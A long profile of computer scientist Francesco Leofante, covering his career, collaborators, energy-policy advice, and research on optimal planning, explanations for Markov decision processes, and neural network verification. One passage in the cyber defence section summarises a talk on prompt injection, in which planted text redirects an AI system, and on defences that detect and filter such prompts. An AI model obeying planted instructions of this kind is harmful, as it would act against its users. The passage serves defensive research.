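# Francesco Leofante: career and research from formal methods in Genoa to explainable AI at Imperial College London

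## Education, academic posts and public roles

Francesco Leofante is a computer scientist at Imperial College London, where he is an Assistant Professor in the Department of Computing and Co-Director of the Centre for Explainable AI. Explainable AI is the study of how to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Imperial lists a surgeon and a professor of the mechanics of materials among the centre's members, alongside computer scientists. Leofante describes his subject as AI for decision making, with an emphasis on safety, explainability and alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

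Leofante came to explainable AI from formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a stated property in every case that its model covers. For example, a proof can show that the traffic lights at a crossroads never give green to both roads at once, even in a rare sequence of signals that an engineer could miss in a week of watching.

Neural network verification has the same goal for neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It aims to prove that a trained network's output meets a requirement for every input in a given set. For example, a car's camera system should recognise a particular stop sign at every brightness between dusk and noon, not just in the photographs someone tested.

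A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that would have received a different decision. If a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £28,000, the explanation might be that the same application with an income of £31,000 would have been approved. Much of Leofante's research since 2022 is about whether such an explanation still holds after the bank updates its model.

### From Genoa to London

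Leofante's online CV lists a BSc in electronics engineering from the University of Genoa (2010–13) and two master's degrees, one in robotics engineering from Genoa (2013–14) and one in advanced robotics from the Ecole Centrale de Nantes (2014–15) (Leofante, 2026).

Leofante's doctorate in computer science, from 2015 to 2020, was a joint degree of Genoa and RWTH Aachen University in Germany. His thesis, *Optimal Planning Modulo Theories*, lists both universities on the title page and an advisor at each, Armando Tacchella in Genoa and Erika Ábrahám in Aachen. He also spent a research stay with the artificial intelligence group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona.

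The thesis is about automated planning, the computation of a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. During those years he also won a 2018 competition for simulated logistics robots. Alongside planning, he pursued what he calls a "parallel research stream" on safety guarantees for systems that contain machine-learning components, with papers from 2016 onwards. His later work on neural networks therefore grew out of research he began in Genoa and Aachen, before he moved to London.

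Leofante joined Imperial in October 2019 and returned to Italy to defend his doctorate in January 2020. In his CV, he lists the Imperial post, as a Research Associate in the Department of Computing, as starting in 2020. He probably began work before finishing the degree and counts the post from the year he finished. He joined the Centre for Explainable AI in November 2021.

A month later Leofante won an Imperial College Research Fellowship, which he values at about £250,000 over four years from 2022. It is by far the largest grant he lists. His research in this period included *ConTrust*, an Imperial-funded project on robust contrastive explanations for deep neural networks. Contrastive explanations show why a network produced one outcome rather than another. He moved to the assistant professorship in September 2025, before the four-year fellowship ended.

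The other awards are small, though they show which communities he moves in:

- a €2,000 mobility grant from the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence in 2019
- £3,000 and a place on Imperial's TechCelerate accelerator programme in 2021
- £4,500 in 2023 from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, under a UK–Italy visiting scheme for trustworthy AI
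- an AINet Fellowship from the German Academic Exchange Service in 2024, in a year when the scheme's theme was safety and security in AI

In 2023 Imperial also gave him an award for supporting research staff and students. Since 2021 he has worked as an AI consultant through Imperial Consultants, the university's consulting company.

### Collaborators

Leofante and Tacchella wrote papers together on plans for factory robots, on getting a humanoid robot to stand up safely, and on making myocontrol, the control of a device through muscle signals, more reliable. They published together until 2020, ending with work on the verification of neural networks.

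Ábrahám co-authored the planning work and some of the early safety papers. Ábrahám and Leofante later resumed their collaboration on a new subject, publishing in 2025 and 2026 with Einar Broch Johnsen of the University of Oslo and others on explanations for Markov decision processes. These are a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Leofante had visited Johnsen's group in November 2022, expecting to discuss planning and logic solvers.

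Leofante's first regular co-author at Imperial was Alessio Lomuscio. His CV lists six papers they wrote with various colleagues between 2021 and 2023. Most concern the verification or repair of neural networks, including work on aircraft systems with Boeing. Two of the 2023 papers are about explanations for systems in which people and neural networks act together. One of these, which has formal verification in its title, combines his earlier training with his newer subject.

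Leofante's longest-running partnership in explainable AI is with Francesca Toni, Professor in Computational Logic at Imperial, Antonio Rago, now an Honorary Lecturer there, and Junqi Jiang. Leofante lists seven papers with all three, from 2023 to 2026. Jiang is the first author of every one, though he and Leofante contributed equally to the earliest. The papers are mainly about finding counterfactual explanations that remain valid when the model changes. Toni and Rago also worked with Leofante on computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasons for and against a claim and works out which of them can be accepted.

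With Luca Marzari, Ferdinando Cicalese and Alessandro Farinelli, Leofante studied what can be guaranteed about an explanation with a stated probability. They published this work in a 2024 conference paper and a 2026 journal article. Leofante also co-wrote the book *Robust Explainable AI* (2025) with Matthew Wicker.

### REAL Lab and teaching

Leofante now directs a small group, REAL Lab, which says it aims to make AI systems transparent, trustworthy and accountable by explaining models' decisions and providing "rigorous guarantees when those decisions matter most". Its team page lists two doctoral students, Mansi (who publishes under one name) and Emanuele Albini. The advertised topics go well beyond counterfactuals, to privacy leaks in generative AI and to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a model by examining its internal workings.

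Mansi began in October 2025 and is the only current doctoral student listed in Leofante's CV of January 2026. The CV describes the project as "AI alignment", while the lab's page describes it as interpretability and privacy in generative AI. The two descriptions may overlap. In 2026 Mansi, Toni and two others released a paper on concept unlearning, a way of removing unwanted associations from a trained generative model, which could fit either description. Leofante is not an author of the paper. Before 2025 he had co-supervised two doctoral students, one on robust explainable AI and the other on explanations for data that unfold over time, along with five master's and four undergraduate projects.

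His largest class is Discrete Maths, Logic and Reasoning, an introductory course he taught to about 270 undergraduates in 2025. He has also taught a master's course on ethics, fairness and explanation in AI since 2024, to about 50 students. At Genoa, he taught a course on planning in 2020 and a doctoral course on safe and explainable AI in 2025.

### Energy and critical infrastructure

Outside the university, Leofante has worked mostly on energy. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2024) named him chair of a one-day "bridge" at its 2025 conference in Philadelphia, a meeting to introduce explainable AI researchers to people who work on energy and infrastructure. The other five committee members were Toni, André Artelt of Bielefeld University, Demetrios Eliades of the University of Cyprus, the environmental engineer Anna Korre of Imperial, and Tim Miller of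 the University of Queensland. All six wrote the article "Explainable AI, Energy and Critical Infrastructure Systems", which *AI Magazine* published in 2025.

The organisers write on the event's website, which Imperial College London hosts, that environmental pressures push the operators of power grids, water networks and transport systems towards automation. They consider AI suited to the job because it can process huge amounts of mixed data under uncertainty. However, most of the AI techniques in use cannot explain their decisions, which limits their use in high-stakes settings. The organisers say explanations could partly remove this obstacle, and they hope for fairer and more transparent systems. Speakers included academics, a researcher from DeepMind and a representative of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid.

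*Explainable AI in Energy and Critical Infrastructure Systems*, the announcement of a July 2026 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, presents a later version of the case. Leofante wrote it with Artelt, Kyri Baker of the University of Colorado Boulder and Barbara Hammer of Bielefeld. They add a legal reason, which is that the European AI Act requires transparency that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability" in this area. They also say that explanation methods still need to incorporate engineers' knowledge of a network's physics and handle uncertainty and very different time horizons. (An operator balances a grid from minute to minute and plans cables decades ahead, and one style of explanation is unlikely to suit both tasks.) They write that the field also needs benchmarks and ways to evaluate explanations.

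The four organisers call the solutions on offer "promising, yet unexplored", and their whole argument seems best read that way. It is a good case for doing the research, but it does not establish that any existing technique would satisfy the law or help an operator in a control room. Leofante's own results are another reason for caution. In the abstract of a seminar at Imperial College London, he said that recent work had exposed severe problems with the robustness of leading methods for counterfactual explanations, which may make the explanations invalid. An operator who acted on an invalid explanation could be worse off than one who had none.

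### Advice to Parliament and the regulator

Leofante contributed to POSTnote 735, *Energy security and AI* (2024), a short briefing for members of the UK Parliament that the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology published in December 2024. It covers uses of AI in the energy sector, barriers to wider adoption and policy options. Daniel Lewis, an anthropology doctoral student, produced it during a three-month fellowship. According to Durham University's *Durham researcher informs UK energy security and AI policy* (2025), the work involved interviews with energy companies, academics, charities and regulators, among others. Leofante lists himself as a contributor, not as an author.

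Several passages in the briefing relate to his interests. The extract in REGlobal's *AI to drive UK's energy transition towards net zero* links the difficulty of explaining AI decisions to weaker confidence and slower uptake in the energy sector. It also reports that academics see a need for "explainable and contestable AI", in which people and machines interact to explain a decision and revise it. The briefing attributes this view only to "academic stakeholders". Leofante, the first author of the 2024 paper "Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation", may have been one of several people who expressed it. Other interviewees were less enthusiastic, and some expected AI to make very little difference to the energy system within ten years.

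In 2025 he talked about the same questions with Lewis on *Episode 20* of Imperial College London's Energy Futures Podcast, hosted by Aidan Rhodes. In the running order, counterfactual explanations and transparency take up seven and a half minutes. Leofante recorded another episode that year, on AI for critical infrastructure.

Leofante also lists himself as a member of the expert panel of the AI Regulation Lab for 2025–26. The lab is a table-top exercise run by Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain. Energy companies and their partners present a real or imagined use of AI, and an independent panel of specialists in AI, energy and regulation guides a discussion of how well it meets Ofgem's guidance on ethical AI and the wider rules. Panellists are expected to attend each session in person for a full day, according to Ofgem's advertisement for the role, *AI Regulation Lab Expert Panel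 Member*.

Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab October 2025* (2025) gives an idea of what such a day involves. Participants discussed two invented cases: a customer-service chatbot that would analyse the sentiment of messages to pass vulnerable customers to a human, and a machine-learning system for planning infrastructure with fewer delays. They worried about misclassification, asked for decisions that somebody could explain, and wanted audit trails and a "kill-switch". A counterfactual explanation would suit the case of a person whom the chatbot failed to recognise as vulnerable. Ofgem does not identify the panellists and presents the findings as the views of those who took part, so no finding can be attributed to Leofante. Taking part also does not amount to approval of a company's system.

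In the same year he was a mentor on Imperial's AI Policy Fellowship for senior civil servants. According to Imperial College London's *Policy engagement*, the 2025 group had twenty people and ran for nine months. One of their project topics was how to tailor explainable AI to safety-critical uses.

### Cyber defence

Leofante has recently extended the argument for explainable AI to computer security. He is an organiser of a 2026 workshop on the subject and spoke about it at the AI Summit London the same year. The record of the talk is AI Summit London's own summary, *Explainable AI*, which is not in his words and may be more enthusiastic than he was.

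According to the summary, he argued that opacity is itself a security weakness, because attackers can exploit behaviour that defenders do not understand. One example was prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system reads. Feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input by their influence on the output, could show defenders which words triggered the bad behaviour. With counterfactual reasoning, they could vary the input, see which changes alter the output, and use the dangerous patterns to block or flag similar prompts in advance. They could also use mechanistic interpretability to look for suspicious activity inside the model.

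Here a defender uses the counterfactual to decide what to filter, whereas the applicant in the loan example uses it to decide what to change. The idea is plausible, but the summary gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is hard to know how much protection the methods would add. Attackers can also rephrase their prompts, and a filter that worked before may miss the new wording.

The talk also covered concept unlearning in text-to-image models. Leofante criticised earlier methods as shallow and easy to get around, and described a technique from his laboratory that rearranges related concepts inside the model to remove the harmful association while preserving the model's ability to produce good images. This sounds very much like the method Mansi and colleagues developed in their 2026 paper.

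## Doctoral research: computing the best plans for robots

A robot that collects parts, feeds them to machines and delivers the result can do these jobs in many orders, some of which waste minutes. Leofante pointed out in *Optimal Multi-robot Task Planning* (2018) that the successful methods for his test problem relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually find a decent plan but don't guarantee its quality. In his thesis, *Optimal Planning Modulo Theories*, he tries to provide that guarantee by turning planning problems into logic.

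### From a plan to a formula

In one small example in the thesis, a robot starts in the north-west corner of a four-by-four grid, facing south, and has to reach the south-east corner. Each move uses one unit of energy, or two if the robot must turn first. The robot's state consists of three numbers, for its column, row and direction.

To find out whether six moves are enough, Leofante makes seven copies of these variables, one for the start and one for the state after each move. He then writes a long formula that fixes the first copy at the starting corner and the last at the goal, and links each copy to the next through the rules for every action. Moving south, for example, requires a row number below 4 and raises it by one. Variables that an action does not affect keep their values.

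Every way of making the formula true corresponds to a plan, and if there is none, no plan of that length exists. The grid formula has no solution with five moves and twenty with six, one for each shortest route. The lowest-cost route goes three moves south and then three east, at a cost of 7. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman introduced this approach in 1992 for problems with only true-or-false facts. Leofante's problems also contain quantities such as time, distance and cost, so he needed solvers that can handle arithmetic.

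### How the solvers work

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the task of deciding whether a logical formula that also contains arithmetic can be made true. The thesis explains it with a formula that has three conditions on the real numbers x and y:

x ≥ y, and (y > 0 or x > 0), and y ≤ 0.

An SMT solver first replaces each arithmetic condition with a true-or-false variable, using p1 for x ≥ y, p2 for y > 0 and p3 for x > 0. Since y ≤ 0 is the opposite of y > 0, it becomes "not p2". The result is the purely logical formula "p1 and (p2 or p3) and not p2". The solver searches over true and false values and finds that p1 and p3 must be true and p2 false. It then checks whether any numbers satisfy x ≥ y, x > 0 and y ≤ 0 together. Some do, such as x = 1 and y = 0, so the original formula can be satisfied.

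Suppose the formula also required x ≤ −1. The logical search would then propose that x > 0 and x ≤ −1 are both true. The arithmetic check would reject this and return a new rule that the two conditions cannot hold together. The search would have no options left, and the solver would report that the formula is unsatisfiable. On a real problem, the search and the check can repeat this exchange a great many times.

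Optimization modulo theories (OMT) extends this to finding the best solution. To make y as large as possible in the original formula, the solver takes the true-or-false choice it has found and computes the largest y that this choice allows, which is 0. It then adds the requirement y > 0 and searches again. Here the search fails at once. In a larger problem, the solver may improve the answer many times before a search fails, which proves that no better solution exists.

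### The model factory

Leofante tested the idea on a simulated version of the RoboCup Logistics League, in which two teams of three robots compete in the same model factory. Each team first explores 12 zones to find its machines. It then makes products to order by carrying parts between machines that supply bases, mount coloured rings, add caps and accept deliveries. Orders arrive during the game with a delivery window, so a team cannot plan everything before the game and has little time to plan during it.

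Exploration is harder than it looks. The solver has to divide the zones among three robots so that the longest trip is as short as possible, which is a variant of the travelling salesman problem. With the first encoding (the way of writing the problem as a formula), this took almost five minutes. Leofante tried six encodings, all on the same solver, νZ.

| Encoding | Main change | Seconds for 12 zones |
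|---|---|---|
| A | First version | 286.70 |
| B | States that part of a trip is never longer than the whole | 255.55 |
| C | Gives one chosen zone to a fixed robot | 81.64 |
| D | Lists the values each position can take | 54.17 |
| E | Uses true-or-false variables for positions | Over 300 |
| F | Records which robot visits each zone and simplifies the objective | 36.21 |

In encoding A, the solver could detect that a robot's trip was too long only after it had chosen all of that robot's zones. Encoding B was meant to detect this earlier, and helped a little. Encoding C helped much more by reducing symmetry. All three robots start from the same place, so swapping two robots' routes gives an equally good plan, and the solver had been spending time on these duplicates. Assigning one zone to a particular robot removed enough of them to cut the time by two thirds.

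Encoding F made the objective linear. The earlier versions multiplied each robot's distance by a marker for whether its trip was the longest. In F, Leofante required robot 1 to have the longest trip and had the solver minimise its distance. He also replaced exact distances with "at least" conditions, which is safe because the minimisation pushes each distance down to its true value. On 100 common factory layouts with a two-minute limit, F solved 66, but only 46 when he put the exact distances back. The method was still far from dependable, since even the best encoding failed to solve a third of the layouts in the time allowed.

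### Production and simulated games

The production encoding, which Leofante developed with Erika Ábrahám, saves space by describing one generic robot at each step instead of all three. When a particular robot or machine acts, the formula copies that robot's or machine's state from the last step that involved it. The solver's reward is larger the earlier a product arrives before its deadline.

The tests covered 100 problems with a limit of 60 seconds. Each required a single product of the simplest kind, a base with a cap and no rings, which still takes eleven actions to make. The OMT approach solved all 100 with one, two and three robots, in an average of 0.79, 7.06 and 19.45 seconds respectively. POPF, an existing planner that can reason about time, also solved all 100 with one robot, but only 19 with two and 9 with three.

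The comparison with POPF was uneven, because POPF is a general planner that reads a standard description of the problem, whereas Leofante's formulas were built by hand for this game. SMTPlan, which translates standard descriptions into formulas automatically, ran on the same solver as Leofante's encoding and solved nothing within the limit. The hand-made encoding therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of solver.

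The third robot helped little with such a simple order. It nearly tripled the solving time but shortened the average plan only from 51.98 to 51.85 seconds.

Even a good plan can fail when robots carry it out, so Leofante also tested the plans in full simulated games. Tim Niemueller of Aachen connected the solver to a rule-based control program that hands out tasks, monitors the robots and can request a new plan when something goes wrong. In 100 games against the reigning league champions' system, which chooses actions by rules instead of computing an optimal plan, Leofante's team had a median delivery time of about 235 seconds, compared with 302 for the champions' system. But Leofante's team failed to deliver in 9 games, compared with only 4 for the champions' system.

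Leofante suggested that the failures in these simulations occurred because the encoding assumes that every machine works, while the game temporarily puts machines out of order to imitate real breakdowns. A plan that is optimal for a working factory can then be useless. In the thesis, "optimal" always means best according to the model, which also used rough travel times, assuming that robots move at one metre per second. Speed still mattered a lot in competition, and Leofante won with this system at the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS) in 2018.

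### OMTPlan: a planner for other problems

A formula written for one game does not help with other problems. Leofante first tried to generalise the technique of looking back to a robot's last action, but reports that this "did not produce the hoped-for results". He then built OMTPlan on a different idea and published it in 2020 with Enrico Giunchiglia, Ábrahám and Armando Tacchella, under the same title as his thesis.

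It is hard to know when to stop looking at longer plans, because a formula for six steps can give the lowest-cost plan of up to six steps, but a plan of nine low-cost steps might cost less. OMTPlan therefore adds an abstract ending to the formula, where the solver records only that an action may have changed a quantity, not the action's exact effects. These possible changes can enable further actions, and the ending includes everything that could follow. Extra conditions prevent a group of actions from being justified only by one another.

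If the goal cannot be reached even with this permissive ending, no plan of any length exists. The ending's actions also never cost more than a real continuation would. So if the cheapest solution reaches the goal before the ending begins, a longer plan cannot cost less, and the planner stops. Otherwise, it adds more real steps and tries again.

The results were mixed. Leofante gave each planner 30 minutes per problem and began with "simple" numeric problems, where actions change the relevant quantities by fixed amounts. A rival planner that uses integer programming solved 139, and one that uses heuristic search solved 130. OMTPlan solved far fewer. The thesis gives its total as 31 out of 213, but the rows of the table add up to 41 out of 208. The 31 is probably a slip, because the printed total for solving time matches the rows. Many of these problems need long plans with few actions in parallel,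 so the formulas become enormous. In others, the optimal solution kept using the abstract ending, so the planner had to keep adding steps.

OMTPlan came first on problems with linear conditions, where the size of a change can depend on other quantities. It solved 52, against 49 for a search with almost no guidance and 23 for the integer-programming method, which could not run on one of the eight groups of problems. The table's printed total is 220 problems, but its rows add up to 210. OMTPlan's lead over the search was small, and 38 of its 52 solutions came from three versions of one counting puzzle. On a farming problem, the search solved 13 instances and OMTPlan solved only 1.

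Leofante also designed a puzzle called Security Clearance, in which an agency must let every security level read every document at the lowest total cost. Authorising a level costs as much as its number and cancels the permissions of the levels below. With one document and two levels, the agency should authorise level 2 first and then level 1, for a total of 3. The agency can also raise a document's priority until it may authorise all levels at once, but the cost of each rise depends on the current priority. OMTPlan solved 26 of 36 versions and the same basic search solved 16. The integer-programming method could not run on the puzzle because it does not support costs that vary in this way. OMTPlan can therefore handle a kind of problem that its strongest rival cannot, although Leofante made up the puzzle for this purpose and says that it does not model a real application.

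### Explaining plans

A section of the thesis already deals with explaining to users why they got a particular plan, or why they got none.

For the first, Leofante suggests changing the objective and comparing the results. In one factory example, the solver had used three robots to make a product in 58.52 seconds. When he added a preference for particular robots, the solver found a plan that needed only two and finished in the same time. A user who sees both plans has a clear reason to choose the second.

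For the second question he uses unsatisfiable cores. A core is a set of conditions from the formula that cannot all be true together. In the earlier example with x ≤ −1 added, the core consists of "y > 0 or x > 0", y ≤ 0 and x ≤ −1. It leaves out x ≥ y, which plays no part in the conflict. Leofante tried this on the factory by declaring the delivery station broken at step 10. In about a fifth of a second, the solver found that there was no solution and returned one label, which referred to preparing the delivery station at that step.

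The result is neat, but Leofante had planted the fault himself. Cores in practical problems can be too long for a person to read, and solvers rarely guarantee the smallest one. To deal with this, Leofante labels the conditions that matter to the user and reports only those, but then someone has to guess in advance where the trouble might be. A core also doesn't show how to resolve the conflict it identifies.

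In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) address the missing part by looking for the smallest change to the planning problem itself that would make a desired kind of plan possible. In their example, a driver must deliver meat to a butcher and coffee to a coffee shop. The truck is at the depot, the driver is at the coffee shop, and there is no way to walk between them, so no plan exists. One answer is to have the driver start at the depot.

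The user can ask for a change that allows at least one suitable plan or for one that makes every plan suitable. For example, if the truck must always end up back at the depot, it is enough to add this to the goal. Gigante and colleagues allow changes to the starting state, the goal or the conditions for taking an action. They don't allow changes to the effects of actions, partly because an explanation such as "driving should use no fuel" would not be helpful.

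Their main results are about how hard it is to decide whether a small enough change exists. The two kinds of request and three kinds of change make six combinations. In five of them, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like deciding whether a plan exists. Problems in this class can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but may take an enormous amount of time. For the sixth, changing the conditions for actions so that *every* plan complies, they proved only a much higher upper limit on its difficulty, so it may or may not be harder than the others.

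Gigante and colleagues take this as a sign that the approach is practical. That seems optimistic, because two problems in the same class can take very different amounts of time to solve. For changes to the starting state, the procedure in their proof tries every alternative within the budget, and each one requires a test about as hard as planning. The paper is theoretical and leaves practical algorithms to later work.

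### Explaining decisions that involve chance

Leofante studies Markov decision processes with Ábrahám and the Oslo group. In these, an action can lead to several states with known probabilities, whereas in the planning problems so far it always has the same effect. A *strategy* gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

In *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues start from a strategy that leads to a bad outcome too often and compute the closest strategy that brings the risk below a chosen limit. They measure closeness by the number of states where the behaviour changes, the average change and the largest change.

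Their example is an impatient loan applicant whose application ends in rejection with probability 0.411. Of this, 0.05 comes from mistakes in the form, after which the applicant always gives up eventually. The other 0.361 comes from cases where the bank asks for the application to be reworked, at which point the applicant quits 70% of the time. Resubmitting 86% of the time instead of 30% would alone bring the total to just under 0.2, the limit set in the example. A specific target like this is much more useful to the applicant than general advice to be more patient.

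The calculation is hard because the probability of rejection in one state depends on the applicant's choices there multiplied by the probabilities in later states, and all of these are unknown. This makes the problem nonlinear, and no fast general method for solving it is known. On models built from two sets of bank records and a programming-test service, the calculation still took a second or less on average. Models of Spotify listening sessions were far larger. On those built from half of the sessions or more, every non-trivial case with a risk limit between 0.17 and 0.33 ran out of time. The starting strategies were random, so the tests measure computing time, not whether real customers could follow the advice.

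In *Attribution-based Explanations for Markov Decision Processes*, Kobialka, Pferscher and colleagues (2026) instead ask which steps matter most for success. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting in Bremen, according to Pferscher's announcement, *Paper at IJCAI 2026*. The method scores a state's importance as the probability of reaching the goal through that state, divided by the probability of reaching the goal at all. A score of 1 means that every successful run passes through the state, and 0 means that none does. When no strategy is given, the method reports the lowest and highest scores that any successful strategy could produce.

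A fraction of this kind is awkward to optimise, because a change that improves the top can also alter the bottom. If the researchers consider only strategies with the best possible chance of success, the bottom becomes a constant and the problem becomes linear, with yes-or-no choices of action. On one set of bank records, the general method took an average of 1,617 seconds and ran out of time on 66 of 258 problems, while the linear version solved them all in an average of 0.02 seconds. The linear version still timed out on some of the large Spotify models, and its scores do not cover people who act less than optimally, such as the impatient applicant.

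For the bank, the method listed creating an application among the indispensable steps, as expected, and marked very long calls about incomplete information as harmful. The harmful score means only that successful applications in the model rarely pass through such a call. Missing paperwork could cause both the long call and the refusal, in which case shortening the calls would not help. Kobialka and colleagues have not yet tested whether the scores help people understand a process, and they list user studies as future work.

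## Verifying and repairing neural networks

In his planning work, Leofante could write down the rules of the factory and use a solver to reason about them. With a machine-learning model, he had only the thousands of numbers that training produced. His thesis lists four papers, from 2016 to 2019, on making systems with such models safe. At least three of them deal with simpler models than neural networks, but the approach is the same one he later used on networks, which is to turn the model into constraints and search for a case where it fails.

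### How a verifier works

To set up a verification problem, a researcher specifies a set of allowed inputs and the outputs that count as failures. The verifier then searches for an allowed input that produces a failure. If it finds one, the researcher can run this counterexample through the network to confirm it. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the requirement holds for the whole set.

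The most studied requirement is local robustness. A network is robust at an image it classifies correctly if no combination of pixel changes, each up to a small limit called the radius, alters its answer.

Most of the networks in this research are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a toy network has one input x and two ReLUs. The first receives x, the second receives −x, and the network's output y is the sum of their outputs. The input can range from −1 to 1, and y must not exceed 1.

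No single linear formula describes this network, so a solver for linear arithmetic has to treat each ReLU as either on or off. If only the first is on, y = x, and if only the second is on, y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1. The ReLUs can both be on, or both be off, only at x = 0, where y = 0. No case allows y > 1, so the requirement holds. If the limit were 0.9 instead, the first case would give a counterexample such as x = 0.95.

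Two ReLUs give four cases, and each additional one can double the number, so thirty can give more than a billion. Verifiers avoid many of these cases by first computing the range of values each unit can receive. If x ran only from 0.2 to 1, the first ReLU would always be on and the second always off, leaving one case. A small set of inputs is therefore usually much easier to verify than a large one.

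A complete verifier runs until it finds a proof or a counterexample, however long that takes. An incomplete verifier saves time by replacing the set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler set. If the larger set contains no failures, the network is safe. If it contains a failure, the result is inconclusive, because that failure may exist only in the approximation.

*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) surveyed what such methods could do. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella had started in 2010 with networks of a few dozen units. By 2017 other groups had reached networks with 1,800 ReLUs, and one experiment used a network with about 1.25 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), although its method was still a prototype. Leofante and colleagues thought general-purpose solvers were unlikely to handle modern networks. They called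 for specialised solvers, shared benchmarks, and networks "whose effectiveness is uncompromised, but whose verification is feasible". They also suggested that verification techniques could help explain models, an idea Leofante later took up.

### A humanoid robot and a prosthetic hand

One of the 2016 papers is about getting a humanoid robot to stand up. Engineers often script the movements by hand. Leofante, Tacchella, Erika Ábrahám and two colleagues tried to make such a script safer and more stable with reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error. They combined this with checks before the robot moves and monitoring while it does. The advance checks depend on the accuracy of a model of the robot, so monitoring can catch problems they miss.

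The prosthetic-hand work went further towards a practical test. A wearer controls the hand through sensors that pick up muscle signals in the forearm. During training the wearer makes a fist, and the system learns to match those signals with a closed hand. If the wearer later squeezes harder than in training, the model has no data for those signals and its output can fall. In one example it fell to zero at about twice the recorded strength. When this happens, the hand drops the object the wearer is trying to hold more tightly.

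Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Reliability of Myocontrol Using Formal Verification*, required the hand to stay fully closed at every strength above the recorded one. Their model was a weighted sum of cosine functions, and an SMT solver searched for a strength at which it broke the requirement. Whenever the solver found one, the procedure added artificial training examples there, retrained the model and searched again. Once the solver found no more, the requirement held up to a small numerical tolerance, but only along a straight line from the signals at rest through those of the recorded fist. Muscle fatigue could move the signals off this line.

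Eighteen able-bodied people then used the system to control a virtual hand on a screen. For the six who used it in ordinary conditions, the repair made no significant difference to how often they completed a task. For the other twelve, the researchers cut the model's output by a quarter so that people had to squeeze harder. Their success rate was 15% with the original model and 47% with the repaired one. A simpler repair, which tested closely spaced points without a formal proof, reached 46%. The experiment is good evidence for repairing the model but no evidence that the formal proof benefits users.

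Guidotti and colleagues still preferred the SMT version because it offers a guarantee and took only a few seconds longer. They expected the computation it needs to rise steeply on harder problems, and did not claim that either method was ready for everyday use.

In *Repairing Learned Controllers with Convex Optimization*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2019) did not need the artificial examples. The cosine functions are fixed, so the output at any point depends linearly on the weights. A requirement to stay closed at a given point is therefore a linear condition, and a standard optimiser can look for a small change to the weights that meets all such conditions while staying close to a sample of the training data.

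On 18 recorded datasets, the average repair took less than three minutes. With 300 cosine functions and every tenth training example, repair raised the mean squared error from 0.0005 to 0.0012, which seems acceptable. With only 10 functions, the error rose from 0.014 to 0.437, on a scale where 1 means a closed hand, so that controller would be of little use. The paper's introduction describes a model "mathematically guaranteed to be safe", but the safety check tests evenly spaced points, and the output could dip between two of them.

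At Imperial, Leofante returned to repair, this time for neural networks, in a 2022 paper with Patrick Henriksen and Alessio Lomuscio, "Repairing Misclassifications in Neural Networks Using Limited Data". Repair is hard because the same weights affect a network's outputs for many inputs. Correcting one mistake can therefore cause others, which a small dataset may not reveal.

### Making networks easier to verify

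Pruning removes parts of a network that contribute little to its answers. In *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues tested whether existing verifiers could check a network once it was pruned. They trained networks of two sizes to recognise handwritten digits, and networks of the same two sizes to recognise items of clothing. Three verifiers had ten minutes to decide whether changing each pixel of a given image by up to 0.1 could alter the network's answer. Without pruning, the verifiers together answered 2 of 236 such queries.

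The results for the smaller digit network depend a lot on what the researchers removed. "Resisted attack" is the network's score on a standard test of whether an attack can change its answers, and the last three columns show how many queries each verifier answered.

| Version | Hidden neurons | Connections | Accuracy | Resisted attack | Marabou (of 19) | MIPVerify (of 20) | ERAN (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
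| Unpruned | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 32.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of connections removed | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 34.6% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Half of neurons removed | 55 | 27,804 | 97.5% | 20.4% | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| Three quarters of neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 17.0% | 18 | 16 | 20 |

The version with the fewest connections was harder to verify than the one with the fewest neurons. Removing a neuron also removes its ReLU and the two cases a verifier must consider for it, whereas removing a connection just saves some arithmetic. Halving the neurons in the larger digit network hardly helped, and the three verifiers together answered only one of 59 queries. They answered most of the queries only after the most drastic pruning.

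The answer to a query can be a counterexample, so a high count of answered queries does not mean that a network is robust. The most heavily pruned digit network was easier to analyse than the original but resisted the attack about half as often, a drawback for a method meant to improve safety. Guidotti and colleagues said that their retraining after pruning had not aimed at robustness, and that training designed for it might help. On the clothing images, pruning neurons did not consistently reduce resistance to the attack.

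Leofante, Henriksen and Lomuscio pursued the same goal in a 2023 paper on parametric ReLUs. An ordinary ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, whereas a parametric one multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope. If the slope is 1, the unit is a straight line, so the verifier does not need to split it into cases. If the slope is close to 1, treating the unit as a straight line causes only a small error. But a network of nearly straight units can represent less, so training has to balance ease of verification against what the network can represent.

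### Boeing's aircraft networks

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used Venus, a complete verifier, to examine two Boeing systems. Venus turns each ReLU into linear constraints and a binary variable that records whether the unit is on or off.

The first system labels an object in an aircraft's path as a vehicle, a person or something new. Its network had about 100,000 neurons and took colour images of 255 by 255 pixels. Venus could not generate the constraints efficiently until the team took into account that each neuron in certain layers depends on only a few neurons in the layer before.

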